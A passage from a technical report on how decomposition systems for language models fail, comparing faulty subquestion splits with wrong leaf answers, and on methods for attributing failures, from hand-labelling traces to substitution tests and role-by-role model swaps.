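The voting formula explains how this is possible. At an error rate of 1 percent per move, a run without voting makes its first error after about 100 moves on average. A lead of three votes would give about a one in three chance of completing the whole puzzle, and a lead of four about a 99 percent chance.

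However, MAKER did not have to choose its own splits. Meyerson and colleagues assume that somebody has defined what counts as a step, and they leave open the question of how to find good decompositions automatically. Their result is strong evidence that voting can almost eliminate leaf errors when the splits are right and the errors are random, but it doesn't measure how often a model would choose the right splits.

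Voting would not have helped if the plan had been wrong. In one standard strategy for the puzzle, the solver moves the smallest disk on every other move, always in the same direction around the pegs. The right direction depends on whether the number of disks is odd or even. If the instructions gave the wrong direction, every move could follow them perfectly, with every vote unanimous, and the stack would still end up on the wrong peg.

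Likewise, a hundred answerers could look up Hugh Montgomerie's mother and all return Anne Livingstone, but answering the root question would still require identifying his father. Their agreement is good evidence that the answer is correct, but it doesn't show that the subquestion was the right one to ask. In one theoretical model, misdirected questions multiply the error, while random noise only adds to it. This difference also means that a retry can help diagnose a fault, since a random leaf error is likely to change when the answerer tries again.

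A system could sample several splits and vote on those instead, but the votes are harder to count. MAKER treats two answers as the same only if they match exactly, which works for moves in a puzzle, but two sound splits of one question can look completely different. The club treasurer, for example, could ask for the costs of tickets, coach and lunch, or for the cost per person and the number of people. A person or another model would have to judge whether two splits agree, and could get that wrong too. Voting also works only if the mistakes vary, and a decomposer that misreads the root question may misread it the same way every time.

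### Answerers who cannot see the root question

Answerers working in fresh contexts below a faulty split are not given the root question, so they can't check the split against it. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies*, neither can the decomposer after the top split. When it splits a subproblem further, it gets only that subproblem, not the questions above it, which keeps the prompts short however deep the tree becomes.

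Every split and answer below a faulty split can be correct. Suppose a charity wants to know which of its two shelters costs less per guest. The top split covers the total cost of each shelter but omits the number of guests. Below it, each total is split into staff, rent and food, which are the right subquestions for a total. All the figures and sums are correct, but the charity learns only which shelter is cheaper overall. Only the top split fails the perfect-answers test, and only someone who can see the root question can detect the failure.

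One of the answerers may even come across the missing fact. Whoever adds up the food bills might see from the receipts that one shelter serves three times as many people. Someone working on the whole question would probably then realise that the comparison had to be per guest. But the subquestion was only about the cost of food, so the answerer reports a single figure and leaves out the number of guests.

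Some sceptics of factored cognition see this as its main weakness. They think much of understanding is knowledge that lies idle until something makes it relevant. For example, a colleague may say nothing for the first hour of a meeting and then point out that she tried the proposed idea last week and it failed. An answerer with a fresh context is more like a colleague who presents a report and leaves before anyone makes the proposal.

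Longer reports would help, but a split saves effort largely because the subanswers are short. If the model that combines them has to read everything the answerers read, the decomposition saves little effort. As a compromise, each report could include a line for anything surprising. The answerer would still have to guess what might matter to a question it has never seen, though the three-to-one difference in guests seems like something it could mention.

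Showing answerers the root question would remove the guesswork, but it would also lose the benefits of separate contexts, which protect against misleading hints and produce clearer traces.

### How much work a fault spoils

The position of a faulty split doesn't affect the root's accuracy in the formula, but it does affect how much work a repair takes. The invented tree has seven splits, eight leaves and seven combining steps, for a total of 22 steps. The table counts the steps that have to be redone if somebody finds a fault after the run and nothing below it can be reused after the correction.

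| Place of the fault | Splits | Leaves | Combining steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top split | 7 | 8 | 7 | 22 |
| Split on the second level | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 |
| Split on the third level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Leaf | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

A faulty split does the most harm when it wastes all the work below it. A misread relation or a false assumption at the top is more likely to do this than a missing case, which often leaves the rest of the tree intact. When the treasurer forgets to ask about lunch, for example, the answers about tickets and the coach are still good, so the repair takes one more leaf and a new sum.

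Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, measured something similar in the written reasoning of Qwen3-8B. The model had to solve logic-grid puzzles, make 24 from four numbers, and plan sequences of actions such as stacking blocks. The researchers used another language model to label each reasoning step. A program then arranged the steps into a tree based on which earlier results each step used, and worked out whether a correct solution was still reachable from each point. The results cover 11,718 pieces of reasoning.

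One kind of fault was a step that contradicted the model's own earlier results. Little work usually depended on such a step, and the part of the tree below it made up a median of 2.6 percent of the text. Yet reasoning with at least one of these steps had 2.9 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer, compared with reasoning of the same length on the same task. In the planning tasks, 79 percent of wrong answers and 13 percent of right ones depended on at least one such step. The model's next check caught only 31 percent of these steps in the planning tasks, 24 percent in the number game and 5 percent in the logic puzzles.

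By contrast, when the model wrongly rejected an approach that could still have worked, a median of 37.5 percent of the text was work on something else before the model returned to that approach or the reasoning ended. This error resembles a missing case, because the solution may lie in the part the model excluded. But it did not make a wrong answer more likely (the odds were 0.87 times as high), probably because the model often found another route. The amount of wasted work is therefore a poor guide to how much an error harms the answer.

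Li and colleagues also measured how much of the text went into steps that had no labelled fault but started from a point where no correct solution was reachable. These steps made up 43 percent of the text when the model reached an answer and 56 percent when it ran out of space, while the faulty steps themselves made up only 5.4 and 7.5 percent. Some of this apparently wasted work was useful, since following an assumption until it fails is a good way to rule it out. Even so, most of the text that led nowhere was sound work built on a bad starting point.

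These figures apply only indirectly to decomposition trees. The faults were mostly wrong intermediate results and wrong rejections, which aren't the same as badly chosen subquestions. A single model can reread its earlier reasoning and change course, but an answerer in a fresh context can't go back up the tree. A wrongly excluded case might therefore do more harm to the answer in a decomposition system than it did here.

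### Faulty splits that do little harm

The combining step can sometimes recover from a faulty split because it sees the parent question. In *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies*, it also sees the subquestions and their answers, and the prompt invites the model to fix any mistakes it finds. In one example, a subproblem should have contained the result of an earlier one, but the decomposer got the notation wrong, so the worker received only "Reverse the following list:" with no list. The gap was obvious at the combining step, and the model solved the parent problem directly.

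If the combining steps in the invented tree caught half of the faulty splits in this way, each split would in effect be 97.5 percent accurate and the ceiling would rise from 70 to 84 percent. But the model can only make such a correction if it can answer the parent question without the subanswers. This is likely near the bottom of the tree, where the questions are small, but less likely at the top, since the root question is usually split because nobody could answer it directly. A combining step also can't correct a parent question that was the wrong thing to ask. In the shelter example, the steps that add up the costs have no information about the guests. Only the last step can detect the omission, because only that step is given the question about cost per guest. If it can't supply the guest numbers, it can at least send the question back for a new split.

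Redundant subquestions are harmless for a different reason. If the treasurer also asks what colour the coach is, the split still passes the perfect-answers test, and a wrong answer about the colour doesn't change the total. The formula underestimates accuracy here because it multiplies the root's accuracy by that of the unnecessary leaf. The extra subquestion takes a little time and could distract a weak combining step, but nobody needs to remove it before trusting the answer. Redundancy can even be useful. If the treasurer asks the organiser for last year's total as well, a large difference from this year's would suggest that something is missing.

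A faulty split can also give the right answer by luck. The decomposer that forgot Easter Monday would have been right about the museum if it had been open that day. Lucky answers like this are common when the root question has only two possible answers. A system tested mainly on yes-or-no questions can therefore get a good score with splits that would fail on more open questions.

### Leaf errors that cannot be undone

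An early leaf error can do as much damage as a faulty split near the top of a tree when each answer becomes part of the next subquestion. If an answerer named the wrong father for Hugh Montgomerie, for example, the next subquestion would be about the wrong man.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) studied this with a puzzle called Checkers Jumping. A row of red pieces and a row of blue pieces face each other with one empty space between them, and the player has to swap the two rows by sliding and jumping. With 12 pieces on each side, this takes 168 moves. As in MAKER, each move was a separate model call, and the prompt explained the best strategy. The model received the current board and returned one move and the new board, which was the only record of the game passed to the next call. If a piece was left off the board by mistake, later calls had no information that it had ever been there.

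On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8 percent on any move. On Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves, but with 12 or more pieces a side it got a few moves wrong more than half the time. Most of its errors came from updating the board rather than from choosing the move. On the hardest moves, its usual mistake was to leave out one red piece from a long run of red pieces.

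Voting can't fix a move that the model usually gets wrong in the same way. Suppose the right board comes up 40 percent of the time and one wrong board 60 percent. Under the voting formula, the right board has a 23 percent chance of winning if a board needs a three-vote lead to win, and less than 2 percent if it needs a ten-vote lead, so more voting makes the result worse. Pushkin and Abbé point out that this may limit MAKER too, because it's unclear whether throwing out suspicious responses would catch a mistake that the model makes confidently and consistently.

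Their own method, LEAD, gives the model a little more context when it seems to need it. The model first predicts the next move several times, and if the predictions all agree, the system accepts the move. If they disagree, the model writes out sequences of the next eight moves, some starting from the current board and some from the previous one. The system discards any sequence that contradicts a move already made and settles the disputed move by a vote among the rest.

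The starting point can make a large difference to accuracy. On one hard move, GPT-5.2 was right half the time when it started from that move, 74 percent of the time when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. The table gives the share of complete puzzles that o4-mini solved in 50 runs.

| Pieces on each side | Separate moves | Separate moves with voting | LEAD |
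|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |

With 12 pieces a side, LEAD used more than four times as much text as voting. It can also fail when the first predictions all agree on a wrong move, because LEAD then never looks ahead. This happened so often to GPT-5.2 with 17 pieces a side that Pushkin and Abbé increased the number of first predictions to 70, which made a false agreement much less likely.

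They also found that different models struggle with largely different moves, so a vote among several models might succeed where repeated answers from one model fail. Another idea, which they haven't tested, is to give each piece its own number so the model no longer has to copy long runs of identical letters. If that works, the lost red piece is another leaf error that changing the subquestion can fix.

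## How to find out whether the splits or the answers are at fault

Pushkin and Abbé could trace the lost red piece to a single step because the correct board after each move is known. In most decomposition systems the correct intermediate results are unknown, so their operators must look for faults in other ways. The table lists four procedures, roughly from cheapest to most expensive, though the last may be the cheapest where computing costs less than expert time, because it needs no reference answers to the subquestions.

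| Procedure | What it needs | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling failed traces | Traces and people to read them | Which fault came first in each failed run | Faulty splits in runs that came out right |
| Scoring against gold splits | A reference split for each question | How far the splits differ from the reference | Whether a different split is also sound |
| Substitution test | Gold splits, correct leaf answers, new runs | How much accuracy each repair would add | Why a component fails |
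| Swapping models role by role | A set of runs for each combination of models | Which role gains more from a stronger model | Faults that all the models share |

It's worth checking first that the answers marked wrong really are wrong. In *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) reviewed 700 answers from a question-answering system that had been marked wrong, 100 from each of seven question sets. In four of the sets, 20 to 39 percent of these answers were acceptable, for example because the question was ambiguous or the reference answer was out of date.

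### Labelling failed traces by hand

The usual rule is to blame the earliest error whose correction would have changed the outcome. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define this error as the earliest decisive mistake in a failed run. A mistake is decisive if the run succeeds when that step is replaced with a correct one, the earlier steps are left unchanged, and the later ones are adjusted so that they are correct too.

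The word "earliest" matters most when the decomposer writes each subquestion after seeing the previous answer. For example, if the answerer names the wrong father for Hugh Montgomerie, someone who marks each step separately will also blame the decomposer for asking about the wrong man's mother. Under the rule, this counts as one leaf error and no faulty split.

The rule works less well when a run contains two independent faults. Suppose the club treasurer forgets to ask about lunch and the ticket office quotes £100 instead of £120, so the total is £160 instead of £200. Correcting either fault alone raises the total only to £180. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, however, correcting a step also makes the later steps correct. The split came first, so the definition attributes the whole failure to it, and the ticket error is not counted. It is safer to record every fault in a trace and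 mark the earliest decisive one separately.

If the definition is read literally, a harmless early slip could also count as the cause of failure, because a run usually succeeds if everything after the slip is correct. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) avoided this by not counting mistakes that the system later repaired.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule and blame the point at which failure became inevitable. If one component invents a fact and a later component meant to check facts misses it, they blame the checker. Under this rule, a combining step told to look for gaps would be responsible for the missing lunch. By this report's definitions, the split is still faulty because the subanswers weren't enough. Both rules are defensible, but counts made under different rules can't be compared.

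### How far people agree

Zhang and colleagues had three experts label 184 failed runs from systems of several agents, which are models with separate roles such as planning, browsing or writing code. The experts spent 84 hours on this, about 27 minutes per run, partly because they had to visit web pages to check whether information was missing or an agent had overlooked it. Each expert was unsure of 15 to 30 percent of the labels, and the three settled those cases by discussion.

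Chen, Wang and colleagues measured how well annotators agreed about 220 failed runs before discussing them, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Agreement was 0.72 on which component was responsible and 0.64 on which step. By a similar measure, agreement on the step for *TRAJDEBUG* was 0.91 for tasks that involved a conversation with a user and 0.67 for longer programming tasks. To decide between splits and answers, annotators only have to agree on the kind of fault, which is probably easier than agreeing on the exact step.

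*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) found much less agreement. Three experts reviewed 289 runs and flagged every step that they thought had contributed to the failure. All three agreed on only 16 percent of the flagged steps, and 56 percent were flagged by only one expert. They disagreed partly because they had different ideas of a good strategy. For example, one expected the system to search the web first, while another accepted it starting with code.

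Flagging any number of steps leaves more room for disagreement than naming one decisive error, so this result doesn't contradict the higher figures. But it suggests that people who label splits should agree beforehand on which strategies they accept. Otherwise, a labeler will call a split faulty merely because they would have chosen a different one.

Small samples also add uncertainty. If 30 of 50 labelled failures come from faulty splits, the true share could plausibly be between 46 and 74 percent. Fifty traces at 27 minutes each take about 23 hours, and halving the margin of error would require 200 traces.

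### Letting a model do the labelling

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether language models could do this. Their best method for identifying the responsible agent was right in 53.5 percent of cases, while their best method for identifying the responsible step was right in only 14.2 percent. When GPT-4o was given a whole trace at once, it found the step in about 13 percent of the shorter traces, compared with 19 percent for random guessing.

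Newer models do better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on the same collection, whose short traces average 9 steps and long ones 29.

| Model | Right step, short traces | Right step, long traces | Right agent, short traces | Right agent, long traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 62% | 57% |
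| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 65% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% | 57% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 62% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 67% | 82% |

All the percentages for long traces are multiples of 1/28, so the test apparently used 28 long traces, and Opus 4.8 found the step in only one more of them than Opus 5. Even the best of these models missed the step in about half of the short traces and most of the long ones.

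In and colleagues think that such scores underestimate the models, because each trace has only one accepted label when several steps could reasonably be blamed. They had each model label a trace three times, ranked the steps by how often it flagged them, and compared the ranking with that of their experts. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 on short traces and 0.44 on long ones, while random rankings scored 0.31 and 0.13. Mixing models from different developers improved the match further. Still, 0.44 is far from 1, so single labels can't fully explain the models' low scores.

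The scores may also overestimate the models' ability to recognise a faulty split, which requires comparing a subquestion with the root question. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in three collections of labelled failures, predictors that never compared one step with another could match or beat GPT-4.1. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) identifies position as the main confounding factor, since a method can score well just by learning where the labelled step usually falls. Zheng and colleagues had more hopeful results with simple classifiers trained on the internal activations of small models. These classifiers found the faulty step much more often than the models' own answers did (48 against 14 percent for a Qwen model on short traces). Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models encode more than they express, but the classifiers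 may also have partly learned typical positions.

Chen, Wang and colleagues found that a model had trouble locating early errors in Magentic-One, a system in which a central planner directs several other agents. The model located 8 percent of the decisive errors that occurred in the first third of a run, 19 percent of those in the middle third and 52 percent of those in the last. The early errors included faulty splits, whose effects often showed only much later. The other two systems in the study did not show this pattern, so it may depend on the system's design.

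If a judge misses one kind of fault more often than the other, collecting more labels won't remove the bias. Suppose 50 of 100 failures are faulty splits and 50 are leaf errors, and the judge recognises 60 percent of the faulty splits and 90 percent of the leaf errors, assigning the rest to the wrong group. It will report 35 faulty splits and 65 leaf errors, so the answerer will seem to fail almost twice as often as the decomposer. Totals are more useful when the mistakes are more random. In Zhang and colleagues' data, all three labelling methods correctly identified the agent that failed most often, though they were unreliable on single traces. Anyone who uses a model for most of the labelling should therefore label a sample by hand to find out how often the model confuses the two faults.

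Better records also help. When Chen, Wang and colleagues gave the judge each component's inputs as well as its outputs, along with a description of the system, the judge's accuracy at identifying the faulty step rose from 17 to 30 percent. Letting it rerun parts of the system to check its diagnosis added another 3 points. A trace that stores only outputs doesn't show, for example, whether an answerer received the root question, which can determine whether the split or the answer is at fault.

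Another way to test a judge is to plant the faults. *ReCast* (2026) describes a collection called Who&When Pro, which contains 12,326 failed runs. Each run had succeeded before one error was inserted into it, so the right label is known. One can do the same with any decomposition system by deleting a subquestion from some good splits and changing a leaf answer in other runs. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones, though. On another collection that mixes the two, a classifier that read one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 only because it did better on the planted errors.

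### Scoring splits against a gold split

A gold split makes it possible to grade a decomposer without looking at the answers. *OrchestraBench* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) defines three measures for this. Delegation fidelity is the share of the gold split's intermediate results that the system also produces. Granularity error is the difference in the number of steps, and wasted sub-tasks are those that serve no purpose. The paper reports results for the first two.

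The test problems combine two small calculations, as in (7 + 5) × (9 − 4). The gold split has three steps, which give 12, 5 and 60. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did 20 such problems twice, once in several steps and once in a single step. When it used several steps, its split matched the gold split every time. With a single step, its fidelity was 0.37 and its granularity error was 2, but all 40 final answers were correct.

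The difference between the two ways of working is statistically very clear, but most of it follows from how the measures are defined. A single step that gives only 60 has one of the three gold results, so its fidelity must be about a third, and one step instead of three always gives a granularity error of 2. The measures do show whether the work comes in pieces that other components could take over or check, which is what Chen, Gu and colleagues wanted to know. We can't judge from a sample of 20 easy sums how well the scores identify faulty splits in harder questions.

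Scoring splits by how many gold subanswers they recover can badly misrank them. Suppose the treasurer's gold split asks for the costs of tickets, coach and lunch. A split that forgets lunch recovers two of the three gold subanswers but fails the perfect-answers test. A split into the cost per person and the number of people recovers none of them but passes the test. A low score is therefore a good reason to read the split before calling it faulty.

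The method is more reliable when the wording of the root question fixes the steps, as in "Where did Isabella of Bourbon's father die?" Yoran and colleagues contrast such questions with ones whose steps have to be worked out, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift an adult black rhinoceros. One could ask for the animal's weight and the most he ever lifted, or for its weight and the record deadlift. If the record is less than the weight, the second split works just as well as the first.

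### The substitution test

A substitution test replaces part of the system's work with correct work and measures how much the final accuracy rises. Comparing splits with answers takes four runs on the same questions with the same combining step. The figures below are invented.

| | System's own leaf answers | Correct leaf answers |
|---|---|---|
| System's own splits | 52% | 63% |
| Gold splits | 74% | 97% |

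Filling in the top right cell takes the most care. Someone has to answer the system's subquestions exactly as the decomposer worded them, because answers copied from the gold split may answer different questions. If the decomposer writes its subquestions one at a time, it has to receive the correct answer to each one before writing the next.

The credit for the improvement from 52 to 97 percent depends on the order of the replacements.

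| Order | Points credited to splits | Points credited to leaf answers |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the splits first | 22 | 23 |
| Replace the leaf answers first | 34 | 11 |
| Average of the two orders | 28 | 17 |

Someone who replaced the splits first would conclude that the two faults matter about equally, while someone who corrected the leaf answers first would conclude that faulty splits matter about three times as much. The results differ because some questions need both repairs, and whichever repair comes second gets the credit for all of them. In the simplest breakdown that fits the table, the system gets 52 of 100 questions right as built. Gold splits alone fix 22 more, correct leaf answers alone fix a different 11, and 12 need both repairs. The other 3 stay wrong even with both, perhaps because of errors in combining the answers.

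Averaging gives each repair half of those 12 points. This divides the credit fairly, and with more components it becomes the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory. Including the combining step as a third component requires eight runs and an average over six orders. But the average doesn't predict the effect of any actual repair. Perfecting the splits of the system as built would add 22 points, not the average of 28.

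The cell with correct leaf answers and the system's own splits is in effect the perfect-answers test applied to the whole system. In the example, 37 of the 100 questions still fail in this cell, and only 3 of those also fail with gold splits. The decomposer therefore produced at least 34 faulty splits, and possibly more, since a faulty split can still lead to the right answer by luck.

A hundred questions are too few for firm conclusions, however. Gold splits alone add 11 points more than correct leaf answers alone, but given the breakdown above, the margin of error on that difference is also about 11 points. Halving the margin would take 400 questions.

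Supplying the correct material can also reveal more than intended. In another experiment, Chen, Gu and colleagues planted faults in a chain of calculations and tested whether a model could correct them. The model recovered from 67 percent of the less visible faults when it also received the correct value from the preceding step, but from 8 percent without that value, so most of its apparent skill came from the hint. Similarly, the correct answer to the last leaf is sometimes the answer to the root question, as in the question about Hugh Montgomerie's grandmother. The combining step then only has to copy it, so the 97 percent in the last cell is weak evidence of how well that step works.

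### Changing the model in one role

Without gold splits, one can compare a weaker and a stronger model in each role. The two models first take turns as the decomposer on the same questions, while the answerer, the combining step, the prompts and the search tool stay the same. They then take turns as the answerer, with the decomposer and everything else fixed. If the stronger model improves results more in one role, this suggests that more of the avoidable errors arise there, as Cai and colleagues concluded about their decomposer. Both roles should use the same pair of models, because a larger gain in one role could otherwise be due to a larger difference in ability between its two models.

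Such tests often leave out some combinations to save money. To see what this can hide, suppose the four invented percentages from earlier came from weak and strong models instead. The system gets 52 percent when both models are weak, 74 when only the decomposer is strong, 63 when only the answerer is strong, and 97 when both are strong.

| Combination left out | Apparent gain from the decomposer | Apparent gain from the answerer |
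|---|---|---|
| Weak decomposer, strong answerer | 22 | 23 |
| Strong decomposer, weak answerer | 34 | 11 |
| Both strong | 22 | 11 |

The first two rows show the problem with the order of replacement again. In the third row, the roles are ranked correctly, but simple addition would predict 85 percent for two strong models, which is 12 points too low. A complete grid avoids these problems, but it grows quickly. Three models in two roles make nine combinations, or 27 if the models are also tested in the combining step.

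Even a complete grid measures only differences between the models in it. If every decomposer reads "after the bridge opened" as "after work on the bridge began", changing the decomposer makes no difference and the splits look fine. A substitution test would reveal the fault, because the gold split doesn't contain the mistake.

### When the measurements mislead

A gold split may suit a person better than it suits the model that has to answer the subquestions. Suppose the root question is how many people live in two counties combined. The system's own split asks for the population of each county, while the gold split asks for the population of each of the twelve districts that make up the two counties. If the model gets any one figure right 95 percent of the time and errors are independent, the first split gives the right total 90 percent of the time and the second 54 percent. Both splits are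 sound, but the system would score lower with the gold split. Recording the accuracy of the leaves under each split shows when this has happened.

Labelling only failed traces undercounts faulty splits, because some questions with a faulty split are still answered correctly by chance. If 40 of 100 yes-or-no questions have a faulty split and half of those are answered correctly by chance, the failed traces will reveal at most 20 of the faulty splits. Lucky answers also reduce the gain from using gold splits, because the 20 questions answered correctly by chance have no room to improve. Labelling some successful traces gives a rough estimate of how many faulty splits were missed.

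A decomposer can also solve the problem itself and put the solution into a subquestion. For the bridge and its tollhouse, it might ask, "Did the town build the tollhouse in 1880, four years after the bridge opened?" The answerer only has to say yes. A stronger decomposer will do this successfully more often, so an improvement after a model swap may come from better knowledge rather than better splitting. The sign that a decomposer has done this is a name or number in a subquestion that appears in neither the root question nor an earlier answer. Another check is to run the combining step with the subquestions but without their answers. Any root question it reliably gets right this way did not depend on the answerer.

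Published labels need the same care, because "decomposition error" doesn't always mean a faulty split. In Yoran and colleagues' system, one model writes several chains of subquestions and answers them from search results, and a second model reads all the chains and writes the final answer. Their category of decomposition errors covers cases in which no chain contains the necessary steps, which is close to a faulty split. It also covers cases in which the search found the relevant evidence but the model hallucinated an answer instead of using it. By the definitions used here, those are leaf errors, because the subquestion was fine and a correct answer was available.

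The label "decomposition" covers both bad subquestions and ignored evidence. That makes sense for the study's purpose, because its categories mostly follow the components of the system, and the same component writes the subquestions and uses the evidence. But it makes studies harder to compare. For a set of estimation questions, such as how many high fives LeBron James has given or received, 39 percent of the errors examined fell under decomposition, and the published figure doesn't separate the two kinds. Anyone who counts all of them as faulty splits may try to improve subquestions that were already good.

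## What published error analyses found, and why they disagree

Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about whether splits or answers cause more failures. Cai and colleagues call the choice of subquestions the bottleneck. *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models* (Jin, Luo and colleagues, 2025) attributes only 3 to 14 percent of failures to bad subtasks and about 80 percent or more to bad solving. Other groups gave their models a correct split and saw them fail anyway. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers set different tasks and counted different things as faults.

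### Stronger decomposers against stronger answerers

Cai and colleagues ran two main comparisons, with Qwen3-32B writing the final answer in both. The first tested six decomposers of increasing strength, with the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, as the answerer, which did all the searching. Exact match, the share of final answers that match the reference answer, rose 11.3 points, from 27.86 to 39.18 percent. The second kept the strongest decomposer, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and tested the same six models as the answerer. Exact match rose 2.6 points, from 39.18 to 41.77 percent.

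The two comparisons leave out one combination, a weak decomposer with a strong answerer. The credit each role gets depends on which one changes first, and here the decomposer always changed first. For the two roles to matter equally on average, the missing combination would also have to reach 39.18 percent, which seems unlikely but would be easy to check.

Another of their experiments uses the same model as both decomposer and answerer. Subtracting the results of the first comparison shows how much a larger answerer adds when the decomposer is no stronger than the answerer. The table gives the gains in exact match, in percentage points, from replacing Qwen3-1.7B with each larger model.

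| Larger model | As decomposer, with the 1.7B answerer | Then as answerer too | As answerer under DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +0.18 | −0.72 | +0.83 |
| Qwen3-8B | +1.73 | +2.12 | +1.86 |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.40 | +4.29 | +1.50 |
| Qwen3-32B | +6.08 | +2.92 | +1.27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +11.32 | +2.59 | +2.59 |

With the 14B model, upgrading the decomposer and upgrading the answerer help almost equally. The 14B answerer added 4.29 points under a 14B decomposer but only 1.50 under DeepSeek. The gains were similar when a model judged whether the answer had the right meaning (4.03 and 1.01 points). The published averages have no margins of error, so differences of a point or less deserve little weight. Still, the finding that the answerer's size hardly matters seems to hold mainly when the decomposer is very strong.

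One possible reason is that the decomposer, besides splitting the question, reads each report, judges whether the evidence is sufficient, and can send out more subquestions for up to four rounds. The small answerer rarely detects that a search has failed. On 3,000 training questions, it searched a second time in only 11 of 6,348 cases, whereas the stronger DeepSeek-V4-Pro did so in about 40 percent. A good decomposer can make up for this by rewording the subquestion and sending it out again. This corrects a leaf error, but the improvement counts as better decomposition in the experiment.

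Memory may also contribute, since DeepSeek could answer over a third of the test questions without looking anything up. The prompt forbids adding guesses or candidate answers to a subquestion, but the decomposer could still use memorized facts to decide where to look.

The results for each question set help distinguish these explanations. On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions link several facts, the judge's score rose steadily with the size of the Qwen3 decomposer, from 55.57 to 69.73 percent, and reached 75.38 with DeepSeek, as expected if larger models split questions better. PopQA asks for single facts, so there is little to split. The largest Qwen3 decomposer did no better there than the smallest (38.39 against 39.85 percent), but DeepSeek scored 46.70. Better splitting can hardly explain that gain, and knowledge, the wording of searches and the decision of when to stop are more likely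 causes. PopQA makes up about a fifth of the test questions, so its results affect only part of the overall gain.

Answer quality can still matter when model size has little effect. Cai and colleagues trained the 1.7B answerer on 2,168 examples, including cases that needed a second search. With DeepSeek as the decomposer, the trained model reached 41.81 percent exact match, level with DeepSeek as the answerer. With another strong decomposer, GLM-5.1, the same training raised exact match from 38.92 to 42.54 percent. The untrained answerer's errors had therefore lowered the system's score by about three points. A larger model could also avoid those errors, but it is more expensive to run.

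The experiments are good evidence that a weak decomposer causes failures on questions with several linked steps. They provide less evidence about the failures that remain with a strong decomposer. With DeepSeek in both roles, the judge still rejected almost 39 percent of the final answers, and Cai and colleagues do not count the faults that caused these failures.

### How a bad question can multiply an error

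Jin and colleagues did count faults, but on a very different kind of task. They wrote hidden rules for chess, Texas Hold'em, a dice game and blackjack, then showed language models records of play and asked them to state the rules. Some rules were normal, such as a chess piece that moves any number of squares diagonally, and others were special, such as a piece that moves in a straight line and then shifts one square diagonally. They had GPT-4o check three times whether each stated rule matched the real one, and took the majority result.

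Models trained to reason at length did worse on the special rules than models that answered more directly. On one chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55 to 65 percent of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25 percent of the time. To explain this, the researchers modeled reasoning mathematically as a series of subquestions and answers.

In this model, the reasoner holds a belief about the answer, and e is the belief's distance from the truth. Each subquestion returns some evidence. Part of the evidence is α times the correction still needed, and the rest is random noise, ε. The reasoner then moves its belief by a fraction γ of that evidence. The new error is

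eₖ = (1 − γα)eₖ₋₁ − γε

where eₖ is the error after step k. The value of α describes the question. At 1, it asks about exactly what is still wrong. At 0, it is irrelevant, and below 0 it leads away from the truth. The noise describes the answer.

Suppose the belief is a single number that starts 10 away from the truth, and γ is 0.5. Each step multiplies the error by 0.5 with a perfectly aimed question, by 1 with an irrelevant question, and by 1.25 with α at −0.5. The last column shows how much noise typically builds up if ε has a standard deviation of 1.

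| α | Error after 1 step, no noise | After 5 steps | After 10 steps | Typical noise after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.6 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1.6 |
| −0.5 | 12.5 | 30.5 | 93.1 | 6.2 |

In the last row, even noise-free answers leave the belief more than nine times as far from the truth as it was at the start. In the first row, noisy answers do little lasting damage because each new question corrects part of the earlier error. Better answers reduce the noise but don't change the multiplier. If anything, the theory is a reason to worry about splits, but the same researchers found that most failures came from solving. Both can be true because the formula describes how much harm a bad question does, not how often a model asks one.

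Jin and colleagues also use the formula to argue that there is always a best number of steps, after which more reasoning increases the expected error. This doesn't follow when α and γ stay the same from step to step. If α is positive, the expected squared error after N steps is

L + (b − L)(1 − γα)²ᴺ

where b is the squared error at the start and L is the level at which the noise settles. The second term shrinks towards zero, so the total moves steadily towards L from above or below and never falls and then rises. In the first row of the table, it falls from 100 towards about 0.33. The published proof assumes that noise accumulates without limit, but here each step also shrinks the earlier noise. Long reasoning may well do harm in practice, but this formula doesn't show it.

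### What the counts from the games include

Two annotators reviewed each failed trace from the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1, QwQ and Grok 3 Mini. They labelled a failure as a breakdown error if the model broke the problem into the wrong subtasks, a solving error if it handled a subtask badly, and a summary error if it reasoned well but stated the wrong rule at the end. Solving errors included applying arithmetic to non-numerical things, generalising from too few examples, and inventing rules. The table combines the published counts for the three models.

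| Game | Failures | Breakdown | Solving: arithmetic | Solving: other | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 3,659 | 5% | 50% | 40% | 5% |
| Texas Hold'em | 445 | 12% | 47% | 35% | 6% |
| Dice | 151 | 6% | 58% | 32% | 5% |
| Blackjack | 191 | 8% | 47% | 41% | 5% |

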